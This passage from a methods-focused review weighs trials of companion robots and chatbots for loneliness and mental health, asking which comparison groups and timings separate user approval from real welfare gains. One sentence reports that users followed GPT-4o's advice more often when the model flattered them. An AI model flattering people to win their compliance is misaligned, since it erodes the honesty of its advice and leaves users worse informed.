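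The 94.1% is a share of studies, though, not of people, so a robot could count as acceptable in a study even if a quarter of the participants disliked it. Contact was often brief, with only one or two sessions in nine of the 33 studies. In three studies, people's enjoyment, or their impression that the robot could think and act for itself, declined over time. *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (Baisch and Kolling, 2026) found that longer use of a robot dinosaur appeared to go with lower acceptance, especially among lonely people, the main customers.

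Acceptance questions also leave out the alternatives. Someone can find a robot acceptable and still prefer a weekly visitor or the money the robot would cost. In the three studies that asked about the price of two other robots, participants thought the robots were unaffordable and doubted that they would buy one.

Only about six of the 33 papers in the review assessed both feasibility and effects on users, so the high acceptance and the mixed results come largely from different people. The disappointing results are also weak evidence of no effect, because the largest study of effects had 139 participants and some researchers tested PARO on cognition, which it isn't designed to improve. The review therefore does not prove that people like robots that do nothing for them.

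### A robot seal, the same seal switched off, and usual care

Whether a robot seems to help can depend on what it is compared with, as an Australian trial of PARO shows. PARO is a robotic baby harp seal that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, makes seal noises, and responds to the person holding it. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland. They randomised whole homes so that residents in one group wouldn't come across another group's seal. Nine homes got PARO, ten got the same seal with its robotics disabled, and nine continued with usual care.

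A research assistant handed over the seal with a fixed script, left, and came back 15 minutes later, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In earlier PARO studies, a person had led the sessions, which made it hard to separate the robot's effect from that person's. In this trial, both seal groups got the same short visits and the same soft object to hold, but only the PARO group's seal moved, made sounds and responded.

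The researchers filmed residents for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it, and coders timed how long each person looked at the seal, talked, or showed pleasure or agitation. Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks on a scale from 14 to 70. After ten weeks the results were:

| Outcome | PARO compared with usual care | PARO compared with the switched-off seal |
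|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | No seal to look at | More (0.61 SD) |
| Talking | No seal to talk to | More (0.29 SD) |
| Pleasure on video | More (0.20 SD) | No clear difference |
| Agitation on video | Less (0.12 SD) | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

If the study had compared PARO only with usual care, a manufacturer could have advertised that the robot gives people with dementia more pleasure and calms them. Both claims would have been true of the filmed sessions. A care home that already has soft toys would learn more from the comparison with a soft toy, where PARO's robotic features mainly led residents to look at the seal and talk more.

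PARO's advantage in pleasure was 1.12 points over usual care and 0.79 over the toy, but the interval for the comparison with the toy runs from −0.15 to 1.74. The robotics may therefore account for all of the extra pleasure or none of it, so the trial doesn't show that the toy is as good as the robot. The toy did not clearly beat usual care on pleasure or agitation either, although the robot and the toy both reduced the time residents spent with a neutral expression by about the same amount.

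In the first of the ten weeks, PARO also produced much more pleasure than the toy (0.59 SD), but by week five the difference was no longer clear. A one-week trial would therefore have favoured the robot. Five weeks after the sessions stopped, residents who had been given PARO were no happier or calmer than the others. A few had also become angry during the trial because the robot interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or somebody took it away.

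Looking at a seal and enjoying it are signs of approval. The staff ratings of agitation are closer to a welfare outcome because they cover two weeks of ordinary life. Residents clearly liked PARO, but their rated agitation did not clearly fall. It looks as if approval and welfare diverged, but the ratings are too incomplete to establish this. Staff left many forms blank or half-finished, and the published average changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents. The researchers filled gaps with each person's previous score, which pushes the result towards no change. Their separate estimate for week ten put agitation in the PARO group 3.9 points below usual care, with an interval from 8.3 points below to 0.5 above. An improvement of four points would be well worth having, so it remains unclear whether PARO gives residents a worthwhile benefit.

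*The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018) adds up the costs of the same trial. PARO cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the toy cost $37.26 more. Each point of agitation avoided cost $13.01 with PARO and $12.85 with the toy. The toy was slightly better value, but the difference is small and both figures rest on differences in agitation that could be due to chance. Comparing the robot directly with the toy is more useful. By these estimates, the extra $13 or so per resident for the robot buys a further reduction of about one point on an agitation scale that runs from 14 to 70.

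### A talking robot with people behind it

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) tested BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, in and around Tokyo. They recruited 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and whose screening answers showed they were lonely. Thirty-six of them had the robot at home for four weeks. The other 37 got nothing during that time but were offered a robot afterwards. The 68 people who finished were 82 on average, and all but four were women.

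On the 20-item UCLA scale, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The difference was 3.1 points (interval 0.4 to 5.9), a little under 0.3 SD. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, taken from an earlier PARO trial, which is outside this interval. Well-being on the WHO-5 (0–100 version) also rose, by 7.6 points more than in the control group, but this is less than the 10 points that the hospital study described earlier treated as clinically relevant. Depression did not clearly change. Of the 34 people who kept the robot to the end, 26 were satisfied with it, so satisfaction and welfare results were both favourable here, though the welfare gain was modest.

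The users' written comments fit the loneliness result. Of the 42 comments the researchers coded, 17 were about emotional support. A woman of 77 who had recently lost her husband found the daily conversations encouraging, and a woman of 84 felt calmer, as if she had a companion. Another five were about other people. One user had introduced the robot to her friends, and another was happy to talk to her daughter and grandchildren through it.

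Murayama and Takase take these five comments to mean that the robot led to more frequent social contact. Their count of contacts doesn't support this. People with the robot went from 36.6 contacts a month to 36.8, and people without it from 37.3 to 37.4. The interval runs from about eight fewer contacts a month to about eight more, so the study could have missed a real change of one or two a week. The questions covered meetings, phone calls, emails and faxes, so they may also have missed messages that a daughter sent through the robot.

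A bigger difficulty is that trained operators received participants' voice messages, at any hour, and wrote the sympathetic replies that BOCCO emo spoke. Participants averaged 5.5 of these exchanges a day, and also got reminders, quizzes and messages from relatives. The control group got none of this, so human attention is a confounder that could have reduced loneliness by itself. A phone line staffed by the same operators might have done just as well.

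Murayama and Takase think the result probably applies to fully automatic robots too, because users of those robots make similar comments. But similar comments don't guarantee a similar fall in loneliness, and their own participants valued the human wording. One 90-year-old woman, who was in effect talking to a person through BOCCO, found it reassuring that talking to the robot was so much like talking to a person.

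Expectations may also have affected the scores. Everyone knew which group they were in, and the control group had answered a flyer offering conversation with a robot, then gone without one for a month. Staff from the company that supplied the service handed out the questionnaires when they delivered and collected the robots. People filled in the questionnaires by themselves, but gratitude may have influenced some of their answers.

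### When participants are hardly lonely

Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, gave a Joy for All robotic pet to 19 people in independent and assisted living, and surveyed them three times over six months. The participants liked the pet at the start and still liked it at the end. Their loneliness and depression were low at the start and did not decrease.

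These welfare scores, where lower is better, were already so low that they could hardly have improved, which researchers call a floor effect. Their staying flat while approval held steady therefore doesn't show that satisfaction and welfare diverged. On a scale whose lowest score is 20, someone who starts at 22 can improve by two points at most, however much she loves the pet. Participants in the BOCCO emo trial averaged about 40 on that scale, so they had plenty of room to improve.

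Sometimes a person may still be a little lonely but already give the least lonely answer to every question. A longer questionnaire would detect that. If she isn't lonely at all, the pet has no loneliness to relieve, and the trial needs different participants. An evaluator can check for these problems beforehand by putting the loneliness questions to fifty likely recruits and calculating how far their average would fall if everyone had the lowest score. If that is less than the effect the trial is designed to detect, the trial can't succeed.

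Loneliness scores that start near the bottom of the scale can't fall much, but they can still rise. If the pets had crowded out human company, the scores could have risen a long way, so it's mildly reassuring that they didn't. Rebola and Malle go further and conclude that the pet helps people maintain their well-being. To show that, they would have needed a similar group without pets whose well-being got worse.

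### The more encouraging results

The best of the newer results comes from a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half with an AI care robot and half in a control group. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, report that changes in loneliness, social isolation and depression were significantly better in the robot group. In interviews, users attributed the benefit to companionship, a restored daily routine and more self-confidence. The study appears to be *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), from South Korea. Two months is fairly long for this field. The interventions in the eight studies pooled in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* lasted 2 to 12 weeks.

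Psychiatric News' *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) describes a four-week American pilot trial of robotic cats and dogs that enrolled 50 older people and their caregivers. Half got a pet at once, and the other half served as a control group and got one at the end. Caregivers' ratings of the older people's positive emotions rose from 40.7 to 45.9 with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 without one, while negative emotions did not differ. Nobody interviewed the older people, so the ratings may partly reflect how pleased the caregivers were. Even pets that their owners ignored gave people something to show visitors and talk about. A stuffed cat might do that too, and the researchers recommend comparing the robots with a stuffed animal next.

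Other encouraging results come from studies without a control group. Zhang and Qin describe a pilot in which 15 single older people had repeated sessions with LOVOT, a Japanese robot designed to be affectionate. They became happier and less lonely, and their quality of life and acceptance of the technology improved. This pilot is more informative than *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, in which Tan, Lou and colleagues (2024) lent LOVOT to five women for a week and then interviewed them. The women enjoyed looking after the robot, and Tan and colleagues concluded that social robots can help alleviate loneliness, but they had no loneliness scores to support that conclusion.

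A much larger before-and-after study followed 278 older Koreans, mostly widowed women living alone, who had a doll-like robot grandchild called Hyodol for about six months. In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that users rated their satisfaction at 3.16 out of 4. Average loneliness on the 20-item scale fell from 44.0 to 41.3. Depression scores fell by 0.41 SD, and the number of people at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. If the robot caused these improvements, the results are good for both satisfaction and welfare.

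Simbo AI's *Exploring the Role of AI Companion Robots in Alleviating Loneliness Among Seniors*, a company blog post, repeats a claim by New York State's Office for the Aging that loneliness fell by 95% among older people who used ElliQ, a companion robot made by Intuition Robotics. Loneliness scores in the BOCCO emo group fell by about 9%, even with human operators. The 95% might instead be the share of users who said that ElliQ made them feel less lonely, which would make it a measure of approval. The figure can't count as a welfare result without the questions, the scores before and after, and a comparison group.

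### What else can improve a before-and-after figure

Recruiting lonely people avoids the floor effect but introduces regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time, even if they get no help.

Suppose a service gives the 20-item loneliness scale to 1,000 older people, whose scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 10. It offers a robot to the 160 or so who score 50 or more, and whose average is about 55. Some of them are always that lonely, but others filled in the form during a bad week. If scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8, the group's expected average next time is 40 + 0.8 × (55 − 40) = 52, a fall of three points even if nobody uses a robot.

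That is as large as the whole effect in the BOCCO emo trial. The trial's control group rules out this explanation for most of the improvement, because the researchers selected both groups in the same way and the control group improved by only 0.6 points. Studies without a control group cannot rule it out. *Robotic Pet Use Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes a project that offered pets to people who had screened as lonely earlier. Their scores would probably have fallen somewhat without the pets.

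The Hyodol participants had agreed to receive remote mental healthcare, so they may well have included people who were feeling worse than usual when they joined. The published odds ratio implies that about 60 people left the high-risk group and 19 entered it, which shows how much individual scores changed in both directions. The participants also received home care visits, video interviews and counselling. Most of the first surveys took place in winter and the follow-up in summer and autumn. Any of these could have improved people's mood without the robot.

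Jung and colleagues also found that people who chatted more with Hyodol improved more. This could be a dose effect, but people who are recovering from depression may also feel more like talking. Among the 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness clearly changed, although they rated their satisfaction at 2.85 out of 4. Fourteen people are too few to establish that satisfaction and welfare diverge, but a larger trial should check this group.

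Attrition can also make the second score look too good if disappointed users return the robot without filling in the questionnaire. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by assuming no change for people with one questionnaire missing, but they had already excluded people without valid survey data.

It also matters who reports the result. Hyodol's manufacturer supported the project behind the Korean study, and the maker of Joy for All pets was a partner in the American one, along with an insurer and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Jung and colleagues state that the company did not influence their work, and they published the unimpressive results for the depressed subgroup. Vendors don't have to be as careful in their advertising. A company that surveys its users every month can advertise only the results for the best question in the best month, without misquoting any numbers.

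Observing people before the robot arrives helps to show whether they would have improved without it. Chen, Moyle and Jones (2019), in *The Impact of a Paro Intervention on Depression and Well-Being*, observed care home residents with depression in Taiwan for eight weeks, then gave each of them a PARO to keep for another eight. If depression scores had fallen because people joined at a low point, much of the fall should have appeared in the first eight weeks. This design still can't separate the robot's effect from that of a change of season or the researchers' attention.

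Randomisation doesn't completely remove regression to the mean in a small trial. In the American pilot, the group with pets happened to start three points lower than the group without. Comparing the changes in score gives the pets an advantage of 7.3 points, but the two groups finished only 4.3 points apart. Adjusting for the starting scores would probably give a figure between the two.

### Picking the comparator

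A robot session combines a visit from a person, something new to look at, something to hold, and the robot's own behaviour. A study can measure what one of these contributes only if its comparison group gets all the others.

| What the comparison group gets | What the result can tell the buyer |
|---|---|
| Usual care | Whether the whole package, visits included, beats what people have now |
| The same visits with no object | Whether it matters that the visitor brings something |
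| The same robot switched off | Whether the movement, sounds and responses add anything |
| The same human replies by phone | Whether it matters that a robot speaks the words |
| A visitor or activity that costs the same | Whether the robot is the better use of the money |

*Pet-Assisted Therapy for Delirium and Agitation in Hospitalized Patients with Neurocognitive Impairment* lists a study in which 18 people with dementia had visits with a robot dog, a live dog or no object. The comparison was sensible, but the visits lasted about three minutes, once a week for three weeks, which is hardly enough to affect loneliness. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) describes a plan to compare an active LOVOT robot, which moves around and starts interactions, with a LOVOT that sits still and responds only to touch, and with no robot. This will test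 whether the robot's initiative helps, but not whether a soft toy would do as well, because even the still LOVOT responds to touch.

A useful trial of BOCCO emo would have three groups. One would get the robot with replies from human operators, another would get replies from the same operators by phone, and a third would get the robot with automatic replies. The service could do without the robots if the phone group did as well as the first group, and without night staff if the automatic group did.

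Both groups must also receive the same amount of attention. *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood*, a trial plan for people with dementia living at home, gives each group six weekly 30-minute sessions, one with PARO and the other with psychosocial activities. But if both groups have the same outcomes, both treatments may have helped or neither may have. Moyle and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by including a third group that received usual care, and other trials should do the same if they have the resources.

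A stricter comparison also requires a larger trial. If attention accounts for half of a robot's apparent benefit, a trial that matches the attention has to detect an effect half as large, which takes roughly four times as many people. An evaluator with money for only 70 participants may have to settle for usual care. In that case the report should attribute any benefit to the robot and the regular visits together, and a buyer who plans to drop the visits shouldn't count on the same benefit.

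The comparison group should answer the same satisfaction questions about what it received. If the robot and the soft toy both score nine out of ten, the robot's high score is very weak evidence that people like it because of its robotics.

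## Choosing a comparison for a chatbot: a waiting list, a diary, a game or a person

Chatbots are easier to test than robots in one way, because researchers can run a trial with hundreds of people online instead of delivering devices to care homes and collecting them afterwards. But a switched-off chatbot is not a useful comparison, because it gives people nothing to do, whereas they can still stroke a robot seal with its motors disabled. Researchers have instead compared chatbots with alternatives such as waiting, writing a diary, playing word games, watching YouTube and texting a stranger.

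Some of these studies found that chatbots reduce loneliness and others found that they don't. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared the chatbot with and when they asked people how lonely they felt.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a person, YouTube or nothing

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with another participant, using YouTube, or doing nothing, with no phone or company. Everyone rated their loneliness on a scale up to 100 just before and after.

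| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | 7 points lower |
| Another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | 7 points lower |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | 3 points lower |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | 5 points higher |

The chatbot has an advantage of 12 points over doing nothing, 4 points over YouTube and none over a person. Nearly half of the 12 points come from the group that did nothing getting lonelier. Few people with a free quarter of an hour would put their phone away and do nothing, so the comparison with YouTube is closer to the choice a user faces.

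The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each, and they didn't start out equally lonely. The fall in loneliness in the YouTube group narrowly missed statistical significance, but with only 37 people, that is weak evidence that YouTube does nothing for loneliness. One conversation is also too little to show that Jessie is as good as a person.

In a larger experiment, 1,381 people each used one of three chatbots: the companion, a formal assistant that helped without warmth, or a very limited chatbot that would discuss only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited chatbot. The comparison with the assistant is more useful because both groups spent 15 minutes typing to a capable AI. It suggests that a caring style makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards.

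Participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find because they answered the same loneliness questions twice in half an hour. To check this, De Freitas and colleagues gave 713 other people the questions only after the conversation. Those who had used the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot, so the result doesn't depend on asking twice.

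### How long the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a seven-day study in which about 400 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session. A control group of about the same size only answered the loneliness questions, once a day. Averaged over the week, the chatbot users' loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, an effect of 0.20 SD. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely after their session than the control group.

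Each session lowered loneliness by about six points, but scores fell by only about one point from one day to the next, so most of the relief from a session had gone by the time the next one began. The control group's scores fell at least as fast without a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because people found it supportive to have someone ask how they were every day.

A momentary outcome is how someone feels while using a product or just afterwards. A lasting outcome is how they are doing days or weeks later, when they aren't using it. The week-long study is good evidence of a momentary benefit. Hermann, a marketing professor, called it "momentary relief from loneliness" when Schoenberger interviewed him about the study. De Freitas and colleagues leave open what happens over a much longer time.

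Momentary relief is still worth having. If Joan, the 81-year-old in the earlier example, feels less lonely for an hour every evening, her life has improved on the view that welfare is pleasant experience. But her answers on a standard loneliness scale could be the same in July as in January. On those scales, people report how often they feel left out or isolated, while De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right then. Joan could truthfully say at a quarter past eight that she feels less isolated, and also that she often feels isolated.

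Attrition is a smaller worry in this study. Over the week, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, whose daily task took less than two minutes. The main analysis left out the dropouts, but another analysis that included them gave similar results.

### Waiting lists and products built to treat

Lasting benefits are more plausible for a chatbot that delivers treatment. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College developed using dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group got daily prompts to use it for four weeks, then could use it if they wanted for another four.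 At both four and eight weeks, symptoms of all three conditions had fallen significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

Users rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, so the approval and welfare results were both favourable. They also reported a bond with Therabot about as strong as patients typically report with a therapist. That rating reflects users' opinion of the chatbot, so it belongs with the approval measures. The comparison with therapists comes from outside the trial, because nobody in the trial was assigned to one.

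Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that concerns related to eating disorders fell by 19% among at-risk users of the chatbot, Therabot. Regression to the mean probably explains part of that fall, so Therabot's effect is the difference between the fall among its users and the fall among people on the waiting list.

A waiting list has weaknesses as a comparison. The people on it know that help is coming and may put off looking for it elsewhere. They also get no daily prompts and have no new treatment to feel hopeful about. Staff monitored the Therabot group, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies. The trial therefore shows that the whole package, including the prompts, hope and supervision, works better than waiting. Heinz and colleagues recommend that the next trial compare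 Therabot with an active alternative and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

Good results for Therabot are not evidence that an AI companion relieves loneliness, because the two products have different aims. Therabot is a treatment, with a specific target, such as a depression score, and ideally an end, so a patient who recovers and deletes the app is a success. Use of a companion has no natural end, and the company selling it hopes that people will stay. The main welfare outcomes for a companion are loneliness and time with other people, and heavy use may mean that it is helping or that it is replacing human company.

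Flourish, an app for students, has a chatbot called Sunnie that offers supportive conversation and also suggests activities, many of which involve other people, such as complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomised 486 undergraduates at three American campuses to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout.

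Loneliness on the three-item scale, which runs from 3 to 9, fell from 5.58 to 5.10 with the app and from 5.60 to 5.40 without it. The app therefore accounts for 0.28 points of the improvement, or about 0.17 SD. Without a control group, the company could have advertised the full fall of 0.48, but loneliness fell two fifths as much among students who didn't have the app, probably because new students make friends as the term goes on.

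Positive mood was also higher in the app group at week six, by 0.33 SD. Most of this difference comes from a decline in the control group, whose score dropped by 1.27 points on a 36-point scale while the app group's rose by 0.45. The app may still have helped by protecting students from a mid-term slump. It had no effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

The benefits may be real, but the evidence for each one is thin. The p-values for the favourable results are mostly between .01 and .05, and the trial tested many outcomes. Nearly all the outcomes do point the same way, which is less likely to happen by chance alone. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas, who is also an author of this trial, advises the company and owns shares in it. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that without an active control group, some of the benefit may come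 from taking part rather than from the app. As reassurance, they report that 58% of users said their well-being had improved when asked what the app was like. But that measures approval, and people who felt better just from taking part would have given the same answers.

### When the comparison is another chatbot

Whether a chatbot appears to help can depend on whether it is compared with a waiting list or with another chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a fully automated mobile therapeutic versus a general chatbot* (2026), Kuta and colleagues randomised 147 people to ChatMind, an app designed to provide therapy, to similar conversations with ChatGPT, or to no chatbot. After three weeks, depression had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the group without one, but the difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT was a negligible 0.03 SD.

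The makers of ChatMind could truthfully say that their app reduces depression, but a university deciding whether to pay for it would also want to know that ChatGPT did about as well. With only about 49 people per group, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in either direction remains possible. None of the participants were looking for treatment, and a specialised app might do better than ChatGPT with people who are more unwell.

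Comparing a chatbot with another chatbot is also one of the few ways to keep people from knowing which group they are in. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a two-week trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, in which 81 people got a version with generative AI and 79 got the older, rule-based version. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. If the new version had done better, people's hopes for it could not have been the reason. But a trial like this can't show whether Woebot is better than nothing.

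Reviews that pool many studies can have the same problem. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pools before-and-after changes in studies of older people. Loneliness fell by 0.35 SD in ten studies, and depression by 0.46 SD in nine. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* includes only randomised trials and compares the AI groups with control groups. Depression fell by 0.25 SD more in the AI groups, about half the fall in the first review, and the effect on loneliness was not significant. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different studies, but one would expect a gap in this direction if older people also improved a little without an agent.

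### A stranger, a chatbot or one sentence in a diary

The most important comparison for a companion chatbot is with other people, because it might replace them. The University of British Columbia news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 students in their first term. Each day, one group texted a first-year student they didn't know, another chatted with Sam, an AI designed to act as a caring friend, and the third wrote a one-sentence diary entry. All the students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15.

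Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. But two weeks later, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely. The chatbot had reduced loneliness no more than the diary had.

This doesn't contradict De Freitas and colleagues. In both studies people felt better just after chatting with an AI, and neither study found any sign that the relief built up from day to day. The finding that a person and a chatbot were equally good came from 15 minutes with each. Over two weeks, a student and a stranger have time to become friends, and they can also meet in person.

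The loneliness scale may put chatbots at a disadvantage. A student who talks to Sam every evening may reasonably still agree with statements such as "I have nobody to talk to", because they don't count Sam as somebody. Someone who thinks AI company is as good as human company could object that the scale is based on the opposite view. But loneliness depends on which relationships a person wants, so if a student still wants human friends, an AI friend doesn't make up for them, however kind its messages are.

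Sam's messages were more empathetic than those of the human partners. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and Ruo-Ning Li, the lead researcher, thinks the chance to support someone else may be what the chatbot lacked. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. A later trial could do so by giving one group a human partner who only listens.

After the trial ended, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then the diary writers. Continued use is an approval measure, so students seem to have liked the chatbot better than the diary, although it did no more for their loneliness. This counts as divergence if the welfare outcome is loneliness, but not if it is mood. With only about 100 students in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed an effect on loneliness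 as small as the one Cachia and colleagues found.

First-year students are surrounded by people their own age who also want to make friends. Li and her colleagues point out that an AI companion might do more for isolated older people, who have fewer chances to meet anyone. They also stress that the chatbot didn't make anyone lonelier.

A person doesn't always help more than a chatbot. ReachMD reports a trial that randomised 995 university students with psychological distress to an AI programme, face-to-face therapy or a control group. After 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.17 points lower with the AI than with the therapy on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, with a narrow interval (1.67 to 2.67). PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that the therapy was a weekly 90-minute group session led by psychologists and the control group was on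 a waiting list.

So the AI did better than weekly group therapy, where students share a psychologist's attention, but this doesn't show that it would do better than individual sessions. The result is still impressive because group therapy is what many universities can afford. This trial and the one in British Columbia both compared an AI with people, but this one measured anxiety and the other measured loneliness. A student can become less anxious by practising coping strategies alone, but becoming less lonely usually takes another person.

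### Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a chatbot with word games, which provide no company. The study assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing games such as Wordle. Both activities are solitary, involve typing and offer something new every day, so the main difference between them is the conversation. The researchers checked screenshots to confirm that people were doing their task, and participants averaged 6.6 days a week.

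Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, an 18-item measure of how people feel about their friendships, family and community. With fewer than 80 people per group, this result rules out a large effect but not one of 0.17 SD, the size Cachia and colleagues found. Detecting a benefit that small takes a much bigger trial, such as the French one with 8,000 people. The null result for Replika and the finding of a modest benefit for Flourish may therefore both be correct.

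The groups did differ in their desire to connect. After one week and again after two, the Replika group agreed more that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company right now (about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.5). By day 21 the difference was no longer clear. It's hard to say whether the stronger desire was good or bad, because talking to Replika may have encouraged people to seek out friends or reminded them of something they were missing.

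Guingrich and Graziano were mainly interested in anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. They asked people, for example, how far they agreed that Replika was conscious or could feel love or pain. People who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphised Replika more. Those who anthropomorphised it more also rated it more helpful to their social life and their relationships with family and friends, and by day 21 this correlation was strong (0.71).

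People who saw Replika as almost human were more satisfied with what it had done for their relationships, but their scores on an independent measure of social health were not clearly related to how human they thought it was. A rating of how helpful a product has been is a satisfaction rating, even when the question is about friends and family. An evaluator who had asked only "Has it helped your relationships?" would have heard positive answers, especially from the users who felt closest to the chatbot.

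This finding is a correlation within one group of 78 people, so it can't show that anthropomorphism caused the high ratings. Some people may simply give generous answers. A few people attributed minds to the word games, and those who did so more also tended to report that the games had a bigger effect on their social life, though this link was weaker.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents in the games group had kept playing, but only 22% of those in the Replika group had kept chatting. By this measure, most participants didn't much want Replika, so the trial is not an example of a popular product that fails to help. The result also suggests a limit to all such trials, because this one randomly assigned people to a companion app that most of them would never have downloaded. Replika's regular users chose it, and they may get more out of it or become more attached to it.

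### Following advice

People also ask chatbots for advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 British adults by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what they had done and how they were doing.

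Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The figure was 59.5% for those who had discussed hobbies, since the model gave suggestions in those conversations too. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score, which was no better at follow-up after advice than after hobby talk (difference −0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). If one unit of the score is about one standard deviation, as is usual, even the most favourable end of that interval is a tiny benefit.

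Following a chatbot's advice is a measure of approval, even though it is an action rather than an opinion, because it shows that a person found the advice convincing enough to act on. Whether they are better off depends on whether the advice was good. Someone who asks for a pay rise on a chatbot's suggestion has followed its advice whether she gets the rise or annoys her manager. Similarly, a doctor whose patient takes every tablet still has to check whether the tablets worked.

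If the advice was to walk for half an hour a day, the walking might well count as a welfare outcome, and an evaluator could measure it in steps. But recording only whether people say they followed the advice treats walking the same as resigning from a job. Some people may also have said yes because they thought they should. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following advice when the model had flattered them more. The link may not be causal, but it is another reason not to treat compliance as a sign that the advice was good.

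More people in the trial acted on personal advice than on suggestions about hobbies, so by this measure they approved of it more, but they ended up no better off than the hobby group. Because every group talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether talking to it is better than not talking to it. It shows only that personal advice had no measurable benefit over a pleasant chat. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups was roughly back where it started.

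Within each group, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. The pattern was at least as strong for suggestions about hobbies, so it doesn't prove that the advice works. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better later, whatever the suggestion was.

The timing of the questions mattered here too. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby (by 0.09), but two to three weeks later the difference had gone. Outcomes measured right after a conversation can therefore make a chatbot look worse as well as better. Talking about a failing marriage for half an hour is unlikely to improve someone's mood, even if it leads to a good decision.

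One conversation is little exposure, and career advice may take longer than three weeks to help. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer ones may give better advice. That is a good reason to repeat the trial, but a trial of a stronger model would need the same comparison, because the model may also be better at persuading people to follow its advice.

### What each comparison can answer

The best comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A student union choosing between a chatbot and a scheme that pairs up new students should test one against the other. A developer who wants to know whether a new memory feature helps should compare the chatbot with and without it. In both cases, researchers should ask about loneliness at the start and again at least a week or two later, when people haven't just used the product. To measure momentary relief as well, they can add a short question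 before and after some sessions and report the two results separately.

| What the comparison group does | Question it answers | Trial that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the questionnaires only | Is using the chatbot better than carrying on as before? | De Freitas and colleagues, over a week |
| Joins a waiting list | Is the whole package, including hope and attention, better than waiting for it? | Heinz and colleagues; Cachia and colleagues |
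| Watches YouTube | Is the chatbot better than a common way to pass the time? | De Freitas and colleagues, in one session |
| Writes one sentence a day in a diary | Does the chatbot add anything to a brief daily routine? | UBC |
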